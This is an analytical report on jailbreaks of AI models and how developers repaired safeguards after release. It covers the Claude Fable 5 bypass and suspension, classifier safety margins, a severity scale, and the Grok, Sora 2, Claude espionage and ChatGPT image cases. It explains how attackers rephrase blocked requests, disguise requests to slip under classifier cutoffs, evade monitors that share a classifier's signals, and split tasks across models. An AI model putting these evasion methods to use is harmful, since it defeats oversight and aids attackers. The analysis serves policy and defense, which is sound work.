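Whether an attacker's effort rises exponentially with the number of turns depends on what happens after a failed turn. Suppose each turn has a 95% chance of getting past the safeguards. The chance that 100 turns all succeed is only about 0.6%, so an attacker who loses the account after the first failure will rarely finish. But if the attacker can rephrase a blocked request and continue, 100 successful turns would take only about 105 attempts on average. OpenAI's argument therefore holds only if failed turns lead to bans or other lasting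 consequences as well as blocked answers.

It also requires the attacker to find a new way past the safeguards at each turn, but some of AISI's universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 kept working through long tasks. For someone with such a jailbreak, the hundredth turn may be no harder than the first, so the number of turns offers little protection. This is consistent with OpenAI's decision to focus on universal jailbreaks.

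Longer tasks can still make the initial search for a jailbreak harder. CNAS (2026), a US think tank, repeats Anthropic's report that AISI jailbroke Claude Fable 5 for single exchanges within hours but needed days to extend the jailbreak to tasks with many steps. The delay helps if the developer detects the search, but it slows only the first attacker.

A task that takes many turns doesn't necessarily take many days. One of OpenAI's tests, ExploitGym, gave models a known software flaw and a limit of two or six hours to turn it into a working attack. In another, GPT-5.6 Sol spent several days searching for new flaws in widely used software and found promising leads, but did not produce a complete attack by itself. The time an attacker needs varies widely within cybersecurity, so one response deadline cannot suit every case.

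OpenAI's most severe scenarios are a break-in at an industrial control system, a flaw that lets an attack spread by itself through widely used software, and a multibillion-dollar intrusion into international banking systems. OpenAI said that groups capable of attempting these still lacked some of the skills, staff, equipment or money, and that GPT-5.6 did not necessarily remove those limits. If such operations need the model's help for several weeks, fixing the bypass quickly could interrupt them.

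OpenAI also worries about moderately skilled people who attack large numbers of poorly protected targets. These attacks can be much faster. On AISI's simulated company network, which had no human defenders, GPT-6.2 Astra typically took control in 15.4 hours. If an attacker with a jailbreak worked at that speed and the average exposure time were two days, the simple formula would give a 73% chance that the attack finished before the fix arrived.

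To stop an attack this fast, the developer has to detect it while it is happening and cut off the account. Hundreds of turns give a monitoring system many chances to detect the attack, but those chances are not independent. If the monitor relies on the same signals as the classifier, a jailbreak that gets past the classifier may also get past the monitor on every turn.

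## Claude Fable 5: released, withdrawn, repaired and relaxed

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and withdrew it on 12 June, after a reported bypass led to an order from the US government. Anthropic re-released the model on 1 July with a new classifier, then relaxed some of its safeguards in August and September. Most of the published detail comes from Anthropic, which had a commercial interest in showing that the bypass was minor.

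### Three days of public access

In the month before launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the model's safeguards. SecurityBrief Asia reported that an external bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* reports thousands of hours of red teaming in total, including work by the US government, AISI and private firms. But according to Expert Insights' *Anthropic Releases Frontier Mythos Model*, Anthropic acknowledged that AISI had made early progress toward a universal jailbreak.

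0DIN, a security company that catalogues jailbreaks, claims that eleven other bypass techniques it already knew worked on Fable 5 within hours of release. A count alone is hard to interpret, because a trivial bypass counts as much as a dangerous one.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's partners, found the bypass that led to the suspension. They got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities, which are software flaws an attacker could use. In one case the model also wrote an exploit, code that demonstrates how to use the flaw. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, discussed the finding with the White House by phone, according to Fortune (2026). The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* relays a Wall Street Journal report that Jassy also met officials, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and that President Trump soon afterwards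 approved cutting off access.

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reconstructs the day of the order from the accounts of an official and an Anthropic source. The official said the administration spent hours early on Friday 12 June trying to persuade the company to pull the model. The Anthropic source described a 1 p.m. call that gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of a "national security threat", with no further details. Anthropic received the written order at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

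The order was a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to the models. Under US export rules, giving a noncitizen access to controlled technology counts as an export even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

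If the bypass worked from launch, it was available to the public for less than four days. Anthropic withdrew the model less than five hours after the letter arrived. This stopped attackers from using the bypass, but also left legitimate users without the model for nearly 19 days. Those 19 days are a poor measure of how quickly Anthropic can repair a classifier, because they include the review of Amazon's evidence and the talks with the government.

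### The government's reasons

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* points out that the government did not publish its order, though the law firm Greenberg Traurig notes that a US official confirmed the order. Anthropic says the letter contained no specifics about the security concern.

David Sacks, co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, gave the fullest explanation from the administration's side in a post on X the next day. According to Fortune (2026), he said that a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused the administration's request to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks said the administration then imposed the controls reluctantly. Tom's Hardware reports that it wanted to lift them once Anthropic had patched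 the jailbreak, and that it was worried about the models' cyber capabilities reaching "people who shouldn't have them".

The two sides' accounts differ most on what Anthropic knew when it refused. A developer needs details of a bypass to repair it, but not to withdraw the model. Even with full details, a repair within 90 minutes was unrealistic, judging by the repair times Anthropic gave in 2025. Withdrawing the model was therefore the only practical way to meet the request to "fix or withdraw" that afternoon.

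The blogger Zvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, concluded that there had been no real jailbreak, but that Anthropic should have agreed to take Fable 5 down anyway. He thinks the White House needs the power to demand a takedown for a good reason, and deserves some deference when it asserts an emergency. Anthropic also says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but it objected that this order did not come from a transparent process set out in law and grounded in technical facts.

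The Commerce Department ended the controls on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*, which notes that the controls had followed a 2 June executive order on AI. The department had already approved access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on 26 June.

### How serious was the bypass?

Anthropic's main evidence that the bypass was minor is a comparison with weaker models. It reports that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the openly available Kimi K2.7 could all identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Every model it tested, including the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the one exploit. The bypass would therefore have given an attacker no new capability for these tasks.

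Katie Moussouris, who founded the security firm Luta Security and sits on a technical advisory committee at the Commerce Department, reviewed the report at Anthropic's request. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explained that the researchers used code with publicly known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. They also needed several manual steps to turn the model's output into test scripts. Moussouris considered this ordinary defensive work and argued that Anthropic could not remove the capability without making the model worse at repairing software.

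Moussouris and others in the security industry signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. She acknowledged that her colleagues had not read Amazon's paper, and she appeared to be the only outside expert who had. The letter is therefore good evidence that security professionals valued the model but weak evidence about the bypass.

Some of what Moussouris reported also supports the government's case. She told the Washington Examiner that the researchers were trying to get past Fable 5's safeguards to reach the underlying Mythos model's ability to find vulnerabilities. They did obtain help that the safeguards were supposed to block. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* argues more generally that even limited jailbreaks are dangerous in high-risk fields, and notes that Russian cybercriminals have already used jailbreaks in attacks.

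Anthropic states that the bypass exposed no capability unique to Mythos-class models, but the evidence in its post concerns the flaws that Amazon chose. Known and planted flaws are a reasonable test of whether a safeguard can be evaded, but they may be too easy to show how much an attacker gains by evading it. To help a defender with a subtle flaw, a model must first find it, so the same bypass might also have worked on flaws that weaker models miss. Anthropic could check this by trying the bypass on vulnerabilities that only Mythos 5 can find.

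In *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook*, Techzine agrees with Anthropic that the bypass was minor at most, but acknowledges knowing very little about the specifics. Based on the published evidence, Techzine and Anthropic are probably right, though officials may have had undisclosed reasons that outsiders can't assess.

### The safety margin

Anthropic called the behaviour in Amazon's report a "borderline case" for its safeguards. The meaning of "borderline" here depends on what the classifiers were supposed to block. Anthropic divides cyber requests into four groups.

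| Group | Examples | Treatment on Fable 5 in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Building exploits, finding flaws that other models miss | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
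| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow, apart from mistakes |

Anthropic calls the blocked requests in the last two groups the safety margin. The company deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, so that only requests that look very clearly safe get through. It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

An invented example shows how the margin can limit a jailbreak. Suppose a classifier scores each request from 0 to 100 according to how harmful it looks. Debugging scores 10, a search for simple flaws scores 40 and building an exploit scores 70. With a cutoff of 60, only the exploit request is blocked. Then someone finds a wording that lowers every score by 25 points, so the exploit request falls to 45 and gets through. A cutoff of 30 would still have blocked it, and the wording would have unlocked only the search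 for simple flaws, which drops from 40 to 15. However, the lower cutoff would also routinely block honest users who ask for that search in plain words.

Anthropic believes Amazon's bypass unlocked something inside the margin, while the more dangerous tasks stayed blocked. That is plausible, but the margin protects only against jailbreaks that disguise a request slightly. If the exploit request were worded to look exactly like debugging, no usable cutoff would stop it.

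A wide margin also produces more reports of jailbreaks, because when a developer blocks many harmless tasks, people will find many ways to unblock them. Someone who hears only that "Fable 5 was jailbroken" can't tell whether the jailbreak produced a routine code check or a working attack.

### The repair and its costs

Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the behaviour described in Amazon's report. The company says that the classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. Anthropic's post does not say how many attempts the figure is based on, or how often the classifier blocks variations of the technique.

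Anthropic also says that researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and the new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had ordered the suspension. Its praise for the old safeguards is somewhat at odds with that order, though officials could have thought the system was strong overall and still wanted one known gap closed. Anthropic summarizes the testing in one sentence, without reporting what CAISI tested or how often its attacks succeeded.

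Anthropic said the new classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but did not estimate how much more. Moussouris had predicted the increase. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she objected that coding and debugging are the daily work of defending software, and that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos 5. She added that attackers could use foreign or open-weight models instead.

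Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8. If Opus 4.8 can find every flaw in Amazon's report, as Anthropic's earlier comparison suggested, then a defender who gets it instead of Fable 5 loses little on similar tasks. An attacker also loses little, so blocking those tasks on Fable 5 can't have prevented much harm. The new classifier matters more if the bypass could have been used to find harder flaws, which is the possibility Anthropic played down.

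The best outside evidence from the weeks after the repair is FAR.AI's leaderboard test, which Fable 5 withstood. The researchers combined more than 60 published jailbreak techniques into 1,000 random attacks and 500 expert-guided ones against each model. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) puts the cost of finding a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 with this method above $14,200. A narrow bypass like Amazon's would not have counted as universal, so the test doesn't show whether similar ones remained.

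### Scoring a bypass

Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to rate how severe a jailbreak was, so Anthropic proposed the severity scale described earlier, which it drafted with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reports two examples from the scale. A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safeguards across many kinds of attack is rated 4, or critical. A harmless demonstration of a well-known attack, taken from common tutorials, is rated 0.

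Consider an invented bypass between those extremes. A researcher gets a model to find flaws in the login pages of home routers, including some that weaker models miss. It works on many routers but on no other kind of software, and the user has to correct the model repeatedly. At first the researcher tells only the developer. A month later someone posts the technique online, with a script that does the correcting automatically. If each criterion runs from 0 to 3, a reviewer might score it like this:

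| Criterion | When reported privately | After the post |
|---|---:|---:|
| Capability gain: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools | 2 | 2 |
| Breadth: how many kinds of task it works on | 1 | 1 |
| Ease of weaponization: how little effort an attack then takes | 1 | 3 |
| Discoverability: how easily an attacker can get the technique | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 4 | 9 |

The model gives the same help in both columns, but a repair has become much more urgent. The score could also drop sharply if an openly available model learned to find the same router flaws, because the capability gain would then fall to 0 and, under Anthropic's rules, the other three scores would no longer matter.

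The scale's rating of Amazon's bypass would depend largely on that rule. News reports described the technique within days, so it would score high on discoverability. If Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right, the capability gain is zero and the finding is merely informational. If the technique could also have been used to find flaws that no other model finds, the rating could be far higher. A shared scale would not have settled the dispute in June, but it would have given both sides the same experiment to run.

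Rating jailbreaks by comparison with other models also has a disadvantage. As models with weak safeguards become more capable, the same jailbreak of a well-protected model gets a lower rating, even though it helps an attacker as much as before. That is sensible for deciding what to repair first, but as a standard for acceptable risk it would let the least careful developer set the level for everyone.

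Anthropic promised to start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirmed a jailbreak of the most severe class, and to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock. It did not set response times for less severe jailbreaks.

The Frontier Model Forum has since published its own draft, the Jailbreak Rating Framework. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, it uses four criteria nearly identical to Anthropic's, scores each from 0 to 3, and treats capability gain as the most important. Tom's Hardware calls the two documents strikingly similar and notes that Anthropic co-founded the Forum, but could not confirm that one was based on the other. The Forum invited comments until 21 December 2026 and advised against relying on the draft in the meantime. The industry therefore still had no settled standard five months after Anthropic's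 proposal.

### August: fewer blocks in biology

Anthropic's classifiers originally blocked almost every biology question users asked Fable 5. Moussouris joked that even bee flatulence could trigger the bioweapons filter. Anthropic defended the broad blocking, saying it let the company release the model for other uses weeks or months earlier.

On 7 August Anthropic announced a narrower classifier. Over several weeks, staff had rewritten the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts inside and outside the company for feedback, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In Anthropic's testing, the changes cut biology fallbacks by about 85% across its products. Users could now get help with lab results, symptoms and coursework, while the classifier still redirected questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design.

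The redirected questions had gone to Claude Opus 4.8 at launch, but now went to Opus 5. Anthropic says Opus 5 has less biological capability than Fable 5 and would be less useful to a malicious user. Still, the risk from a blocked request depends on what the substitute model can do, so a developer that upgrades the substitute should test that change too.

The 85% drop in fallbacks measures convenience and doesn't show whether the new classifier still catches the same harmful requests. Suppose the old classifier redirected 1,000 biology requests a day, 20 of them harmful, and the new one redirects 150, which is 85% fewer. If those 150 include all 20 harmful requests, the classifier has become more accurate without becoming less safe. If they include only 15, five harmful requests a day now reach Fable 5.

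To tell these cases apart, Anthropic would have to run the same harmful requests through both classifiers and report how many each one missed. In its announcement, Anthropic says only that it "verified the new classifier would still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content. "Generally" could mean a miss rate of 1% or 10%. Anthropic published a fuller comparison of this kind in 2025, when it reported both the attack success rate and the false positive rate before and after retraining. FAR.AI published its results nine days before the change, so they don't provide this comparison.

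### September: finding flaws but not exploiting them

Anthropic also relaxed its cyber safeguards with Fable 5.1 in September. It allowed the new model to find vulnerabilities but still blocked it from building exploits.

Most of what Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to do was find vulnerabilities, so Anthropic now permitted the kind of behaviour that had been the main reason for the suspension. This is consistent with Anthropic's claim in June that the behaviour was useful defensive work, and with Moussouris's view that blocking it would mainly hurt defenders. The July repair was therefore partly temporary, because about two months later Anthropic allowed a more capable model to do much of what it had trained a classifier to block.

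This doesn't show that officials were wrong in June. Anthropic made both judgments itself, and other developers' models had improved by September, so Fable would give an attacker less of an advantage. Amazon's report also included an exploit, and exploits remained blocked.

How much protection comes from blocking exploit writing on Fable 5.1 depends on how hard the flaw is to exploit. Someone could ask Fable 5.1 to find a vulnerability and then ask a less protected model to write the exploit. Anthropic found in tests in June that even Haiku 4.5 could write the exploit in Amazon's report. The block may therefore achieve little for flaws that are easy to exploit. It is more useful for harder ones, where an attacker would need the stronger model to write the exploit.

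Anthropic's statement that it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1 does not measure the effect of this change, because an attacker who asks for a vulnerability and receives one under the new permission has not jailbroken the model. More relevant evidence would be how often accounts that Anthropic later banned had used the permission, and whether any flaws they found were exploited in real attacks.

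Independent testing has continued since the safeguards changed, but with a different focus. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes 17 benchmarks from the AI safety startup Gray Swan, which cover the later Fable 5.2. Gray Swan found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure. The article doesn't break that result down by model or give scores for Fable 5 from before and after 7 August, so it can't show whether the narrower biology classifier lets more harmful requests through.

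## Fixes made after misuse or public exposure

Anthropic took Fable 5 offline before anyone had publicly shown that the reported bypass caused harm. Developers have often acted later. xAI restricted its chatbot Grok after users had made sexualised images of real people on a huge scale. OpenAI tightened its video app Sora 2 after users imitated people without their consent, and Anthropic improved its classifiers after spies had used Claude to break into computer networks. OpenAI also restricted ChatGPT's image generation after research by testers, rather than misuse, revealed that it would produce violent and sexual pictures.

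### Grok and sexualised images of real people

Users can also ask Grok for images through its account on X, the social network xAI owns. On 29 December 2025 Grok gained a feature that let people upload a photograph of a stranger, ask to see that person in underwear or a bikini, and post the result. The research company Peryton Intelligence counted 199,612 requests on 2 January, the peak day, according to a Guardian report excerpted in Briefly's *Grok AI generated about 3m sexualised images this month, research says*.

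Users didn't need a jailbreak to get sexualized images from Grok, because it complied with plain requests. Bloomberg's *Musk’s X Probed by UK Over Grok’s Thousands of Sexualized Images* (2026) reports that X responded to the outcry by saying it removes illegal content and suspends accounts. This was X's main protection, and it requires someone to find each image after other people have already seen it.

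Several groups tried to measure the scale. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok made between 29 December and 8 January. An AI tool classed 65% of the sample as sexualised, which implies about 3 million such images in 11 days. About 23,000 of them appeared to show children. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the New York Times separately counted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women over nine days. AI Forensics found people in "minimal attire" in 53% of the images in posts it examined from 25 December to 1 January, according to Computer Weekly.

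The CCDH estimate used a definition of "sexualised" that included swimwear, as The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days* explains. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* adds that CCDH didn't examine the prompts, so its total includes images created from text alone, which may not show real people. The figure for children is based on only about 100 images in the sample, so chance alone could make it about 20% too high or too low.

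The counts are also hard to reconcile. CCDH's estimate works out at about 270,000 sexualised images a day, more than the number of requests Peryton counted on the busiest day, probably because the two groups counted different things. But even the lower New York Times count comes to about 200,000 images a day, so the problem would still be large after any plausible correction.

Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom (2026), contacted X on 5 January. On 9 January, 11 days after the feature launched and a week after demand peaked, xAI made its first change, limiting the editing of existing images to paying users. Engadget remarked that this merely turned the problem into a premium feature. Paying customers are easier to identify, which may have deterred some of them, but any subscriber could still use Grok to undress strangers in photos. X first restricted that use on 14 January, 16 days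 after launch.

By then Indonesia and Malaysia had moved to block Grok, and Ofcom had opened a formal investigation, which it continued after X announced the new measures. The measures did not fully work. According to a Reuters report in CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*, Reuters testers still got sexualised images from Grok, even after telling it that the people shown had not consented. CNA gives no date for the test, so it is unclear whether the restrictions still have these gaps.

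Users could also reach Grok through its own app, outside X. British law gave Ofcom no power to investigate images made in the app, but the regulator raised the problem anyway, and xAI blocked images of real people in revealing clothes there too. The company, now called SpaceXAI, later stopped the app from producing pornography for users with British internet addresses, but did not apply this restriction elsewhere. In October 2026, nine months after opening its investigation, Ofcom had still not decided whether X broke the law.

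### Sora 2 and people's likenesses

Sora 2 turns a written description into a realistic video that users can share. OpenAI released it by invitation in autumn 2025, and the app reached a million downloads in less than five days, according to *Sora 2 and the Deepfake Dilemma* (2025).

OpenAI says that from the start it required people to opt in before anyone could use their voice or likeness. Yet users of the early release could generate the actor Bryan Cranston without his consent. OpenAI expressed regret for these "unintentional generations" in a joint statement with Cranston, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and several talent agencies, printed in Geek Therapy's *SAG-AFTRA, OpenAI, Bryan Cranston Collaborate to Ensure Voice and Likeness Protections* (2025). If the statement is accurate, OpenAI had the right policy at launch but could not reliably enforce it.

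Tom's Guide describes the original policy differently. It reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded to a large number of inappropriate videos by switching from an opt-out system, in which people had to object, to an opt-in one. Both accounts may be right if the opt-out rule applied mainly to fictional characters. Hollywood studios and Japanese manga publishers were among the strongest critics, and OpenAI also agreed to block well-known characters from its public feed.

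OpenAI announced the first change within days of the release, while complaining that "overmoderation is super frustrating" for users, according to Fortune (2025). On 16 October it stopped users from recreating Martin Luther King Jr. His daughter, Bernice A. King, had objected to videos that used his image in a "demeaning, disjointed" way, as Gutierrez (2025) reports. The statement with Cranston announced stronger protections for voices and likenesses on 20 October, which was about two weeks after the early release, according to the statement.

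Each of these fixes protected the people who had complained. After OpenAI blocked depictions of King, videos of John F. Kennedy and Stephen Hawking were still circulating. OpenAI said other high-profile figures could opt out of appearing (Ghosh, 2025, *OpenAI Halts Depictions of MLK After 'Disrespectful' Videos*). The family of a dead public figure therefore had to discover the videos and object, whereas a living actor had to agree before anyone could imitate them.

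Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, who leads SAG-AFTRA, told NPR that rightsholders couldn't feasibly find every use of their material (MPR News, 2025). People without a union or an agent are worse off. "That's all well and good if you're famous," one critic told Fortune about the agreements. Blocking one name at a time has the same weakness as blocking the exact wording of a jailbreak, because the next case needs another report and fix.

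### The espionage campaign that used Claude

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group misusing Claude Code, its tool for programmers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had jailbroken Claude and used it to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A few attempts succeeded. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work and that people stepped in mainly to approve major decisions.

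Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse such work and monitored accounts for misuse. The training failed because each task looked legitimate by itself. The company eventually detected the campaign through monitoring because the activity went on for so long, but by then the group had broken into some of its targets.

Anthropic spent the next ten days working out how far the operation extended. It banned accounts as it identified them, warned affected organisations and shared information with the authorities. The bans don't count as hardening because they enforced existing rules. Anthropic hardened its safeguards afterwards by expanding its detection and improving the classifiers that look for cyberattacks. It gives no date for the classifier improvements, but they were in place when it announced the case on 13 November, about two months after it detected the operation.

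The order makes sense because a ban stops a known attacker immediately, whereas a better classifier mostly helps against the next one. But ten days is a long time in a campaign this fast. In one example, Claude took one to four hours to find a flaw, write code to exploit it and get inside a network. In another, it took two to six hours to copy and sort a victim's database. Anthropic doesn't say when the campaign began, so outsiders can't work out the exposure time.

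A ban may also have hindered the attackers less than it seems. Their own software kept track of the campaign and divided it into tasks for Claude, so they could probably have continued with a new account or a different model.

Outsiders can't tell whether the improved classifiers would have stopped the same group, because Anthropic published no figures comparing what the old and new versions catch. Misuse of Claude continued. One catalogue of security research tags Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report with 37 labels of the kind the company gives to groups it tracks. That number, like a count of banned accounts, is weak evidence of how well the classifiers work.

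### ChatGPT's violent and sexual images

Mindgard, a British company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, found in spring 2026 that a prompt that didn't ask for violence or sex could get ChatGPT to produce gory and sexualised pictures. The prompt was a slight variation on one that people were sharing for fun. The BBC reviewed examples, including one of a young woman covered in blood. All of them came from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and showed AI-generated adults.

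OpenAI already prohibited such images and had several layers of protection against them, including automated systems and human review. Mindgard says it reported the problem in May and received an automated reply. Its researchers believe OpenAI then tried to block the prompt, but minor changes let them get around the block, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Rushes To Stop ChatGPT Creating Fake 'S** Crime Scene' Images*.

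Nairametrics reported on 18 June, in *Researchers discover ChatGPT can be tricked into generating sexualised, violent images* (2026), that OpenAI took further action only after the BBC contacted it. OpenAI said it had introduced extra safeguards "against this type of prompt", but Mindgard replied that small changes to the prompt still worked. The exact dates of Mindgard's report and the fixes aren't public, but the second fix came no more than seven weeks after the report.

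Mindgard sells security testing, so it benefits from publicity about weaknesses. Its claim about the second fix also lacks a published success rate, which matters because a variant that works once in 200 attempts would be much less worrying than one that works every time. Still, Peng and colleagues' experiments suggest that a narrow fix would have this result.

In July, Mindgard showed that a prompt that had worked on ChatGPT also worked on Grok, according to Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026). OpenAI's repairs did not protect Grok, so publicity about one developer's failure can lead attackers to another developer's product.

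### Which weaknesses were foreseeable

| Case | Who raised the alarm | Time to the first fixes | Did they hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok's images | The public and regulators | 11 days from launch to a paywall, 16 to a restriction on undressing people | Only partly, in Reuters' test |
| Sora 2's likenesses | Families, actors and their union | Days to the first changes, about two weeks to the blocks on named people | For King, but other figures kept appearing |
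| Espionage with Claude | Anthropic's monitoring | Bans over ten days from detection, better classifiers within about two months | Unknown |
| ChatGPT's images | Mindgard, then the BBC | At most seven weeks from Mindgard's report to the second fix | No, according to Mindgard |

The Grok problem was the easiest to foresee. Anyone at xAI could have found it before launch with a photograph and a one-line request. EU law requires X to assess the risks of its service every year, and Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three reports so far had mentioned Grok. One of them classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle also cites a Washington Post report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. She concludes that xAI removed Grok's guardrails,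 or never built them, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. Her evidence supports the claim that xAI neglected the risk, but the company's motives are harder to establish from outside.

OpenAI says it had a rule against imitating celebrities, so it plainly foresaw that people would try. Testers could have checked the rule by asking for well-known actors by name. The gap for historical figures was also predictable, since dead people can't opt in and someone had to decide how to handle them.

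Anthropic had a partial warning of the espionage campaign. In June 2025 it identified an operation in which criminals used Claude to attack organisations, with people directing each step. Anthropic expected AI models to become more capable of such attacks, but says the speed of the change stood out. It could have foreseen that attackers would automate more of the work, though probably not how soon a group would do so against 30 targets at once.

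OpenAI could have predicted the general weakness that Mindgard exploited in ChatGPT, although the exact prompt would have been hard to predict. Mindgard's *OpenAI ChatGPT Content Safety Explicit Image Bypass* (2026) records that the company had found another way to get sexualised images, including images of real people, out of ChatGPT on 1 January and had told OpenAI on 28 January. OpenAI said it fixed that problem, but Mindgard later found another method that worked. By May, OpenAI therefore had good reason to test whole families of prompts instead of blocking them one at a time.

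### Who noticed, and what made the developer act

Anthropic's case is the only one in which the developer's own monitoring detected the problem first, and the evidence for that comes from Anthropic. The cases differ partly because some harms are easier for outsiders to see. The spies worked in private sessions, so only Anthropic and the victims could notice, while Grok posted its images in public, where journalists and regulators could count them.

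xAI's leadership knew how people were using the feature, since Elon Musk, who runs the company, at first joined in by reposting generated images of himself and others in bikinis. The company was slow to decide to restrict it, and better monitoring would have done little to speed that up. Detection also had little to do with OpenAI's delay over Mindgard's finding, because the researchers had sent OpenAI the details in May. Even a company that can retrain a classifier in an afternoon will respond slowly if nobody treats the report as urgent.

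Outside pressure came before most of the important changes, but that doesn't prove it caused them. OpenAI may already have been working on a second fix when the BBC called, and xAI may have begun its restrictions before Ofcom made contact. The evidence that pressure caused the changes is strongest for the Grok app, because Ofcom links the restrictions there to its discussions with xAI. It is also strong for Sora 2, where OpenAI announced changes jointly with the people who had complained.

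Another drawback of relying on outside pressure to prompt fixes is that it favours people whom journalists and companies listen to. King's estate and Cranston got specific protections within weeks, while a teenager whose classmates had made a video of her would have had to rely on the ordinary reporting form.

### Harms that no fix could undo

Once someone posts a sexualised image of a real person, a better safeguard can't remove the copies other people have saved. X can delete the image from its own site, but the victim may still come across it elsewhere years later. The same applies to the Sora videos. The harm begins with the first image, so even a fix within a day would have come too late for the people in tens of thousands of Grok's images.

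Anthropic couldn't undo the espionage. Its investigators found that the attackers had copied private data, created hidden accounts so they could get back in, and apparently passed their access on to other teams. Banning the attackers from Claude didn't remove the hidden accounts or cut off any access they had shared. The victims had to do that themselves, so Anthropic's warnings to them were at least as important as its new classifiers.

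Mindgard's researchers produced their pictures in controlled tests, and the adults in them weren't real, so there were no outside victims. One researcher did say the images left him "shaken, and in tears". Of the four cases, this was the only one where a quick and thorough repair could have prevented nearly all the harm. OpenAI had time to make one, but if Mindgard is right, two rounds of fixes still left working variants.

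### Why famous cases mislead

These four cases cannot be used to estimate how often later fixes fail. A jailbreak that a developer closes within hours, before anyone is hurt, rarely makes the news. Mindgard's finding might have attracted little attention if OpenAI's first block had worked. Publicised cases therefore probably make repairs look slower and less reliable than they usually are.

Other omissions make the record look better than it should. If an attacker keeps a jailbreak secret and the developer's monitoring misses it, there is no incident to report. Companies also choose which of their own discoveries to publish, and Anthropic's announcement described a campaign that its monitoring had caught. Three of the four cases involve images or video, which reporters can check, but someone who quietly got help with a weapon would leave them nothing comparable to find.

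A fair estimate would need a developer's complete list of confirmed bypasses, including the routine ones that staff resolved quickly. It would also need the dates of each report and repair, and the results of later attempts to break each fix.

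## What company policies and laws require after release

In most of these cases, the developer decided when to repair a safeguard. Company policies and laws now cover much of what a developer must do before it releases a powerful model. After release, they mostly require it to reassess risks and report serious harm. Few of them require a developer to fix a known jailbreak, and none of the main ones sets a deadline for doing so.

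### An early plan for fixes after release

Researchers proposed a more structured approach in 2023. O’Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, argued that testing before release would miss some dangers, so developers should plan in advance how to restrict a model that people were already using. They listed five kinds of restriction:

- blocking particular users, or allowing only approved ones
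- limiting how often people can use the model
- removing a capability or feature
- prohibiting certain uses
- shutting the model down

In one hypothetical case, a company lets customers send more prompts per hour, and a political group uses the model to run a campaign against a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except customers it approved in advance, such as emergency services. It lifts the limit several months later, after identifying the attackers and adding other protections.

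Developers now use most of these tools. They ban accounts, filter answers and reserve some capabilities for vetted users, and Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 completely. O'Brien and colleagues also recommended giving customers a fallback for when a model becomes unavailable. Anthropic does something similar when it sends blocked requests to a weaker model.

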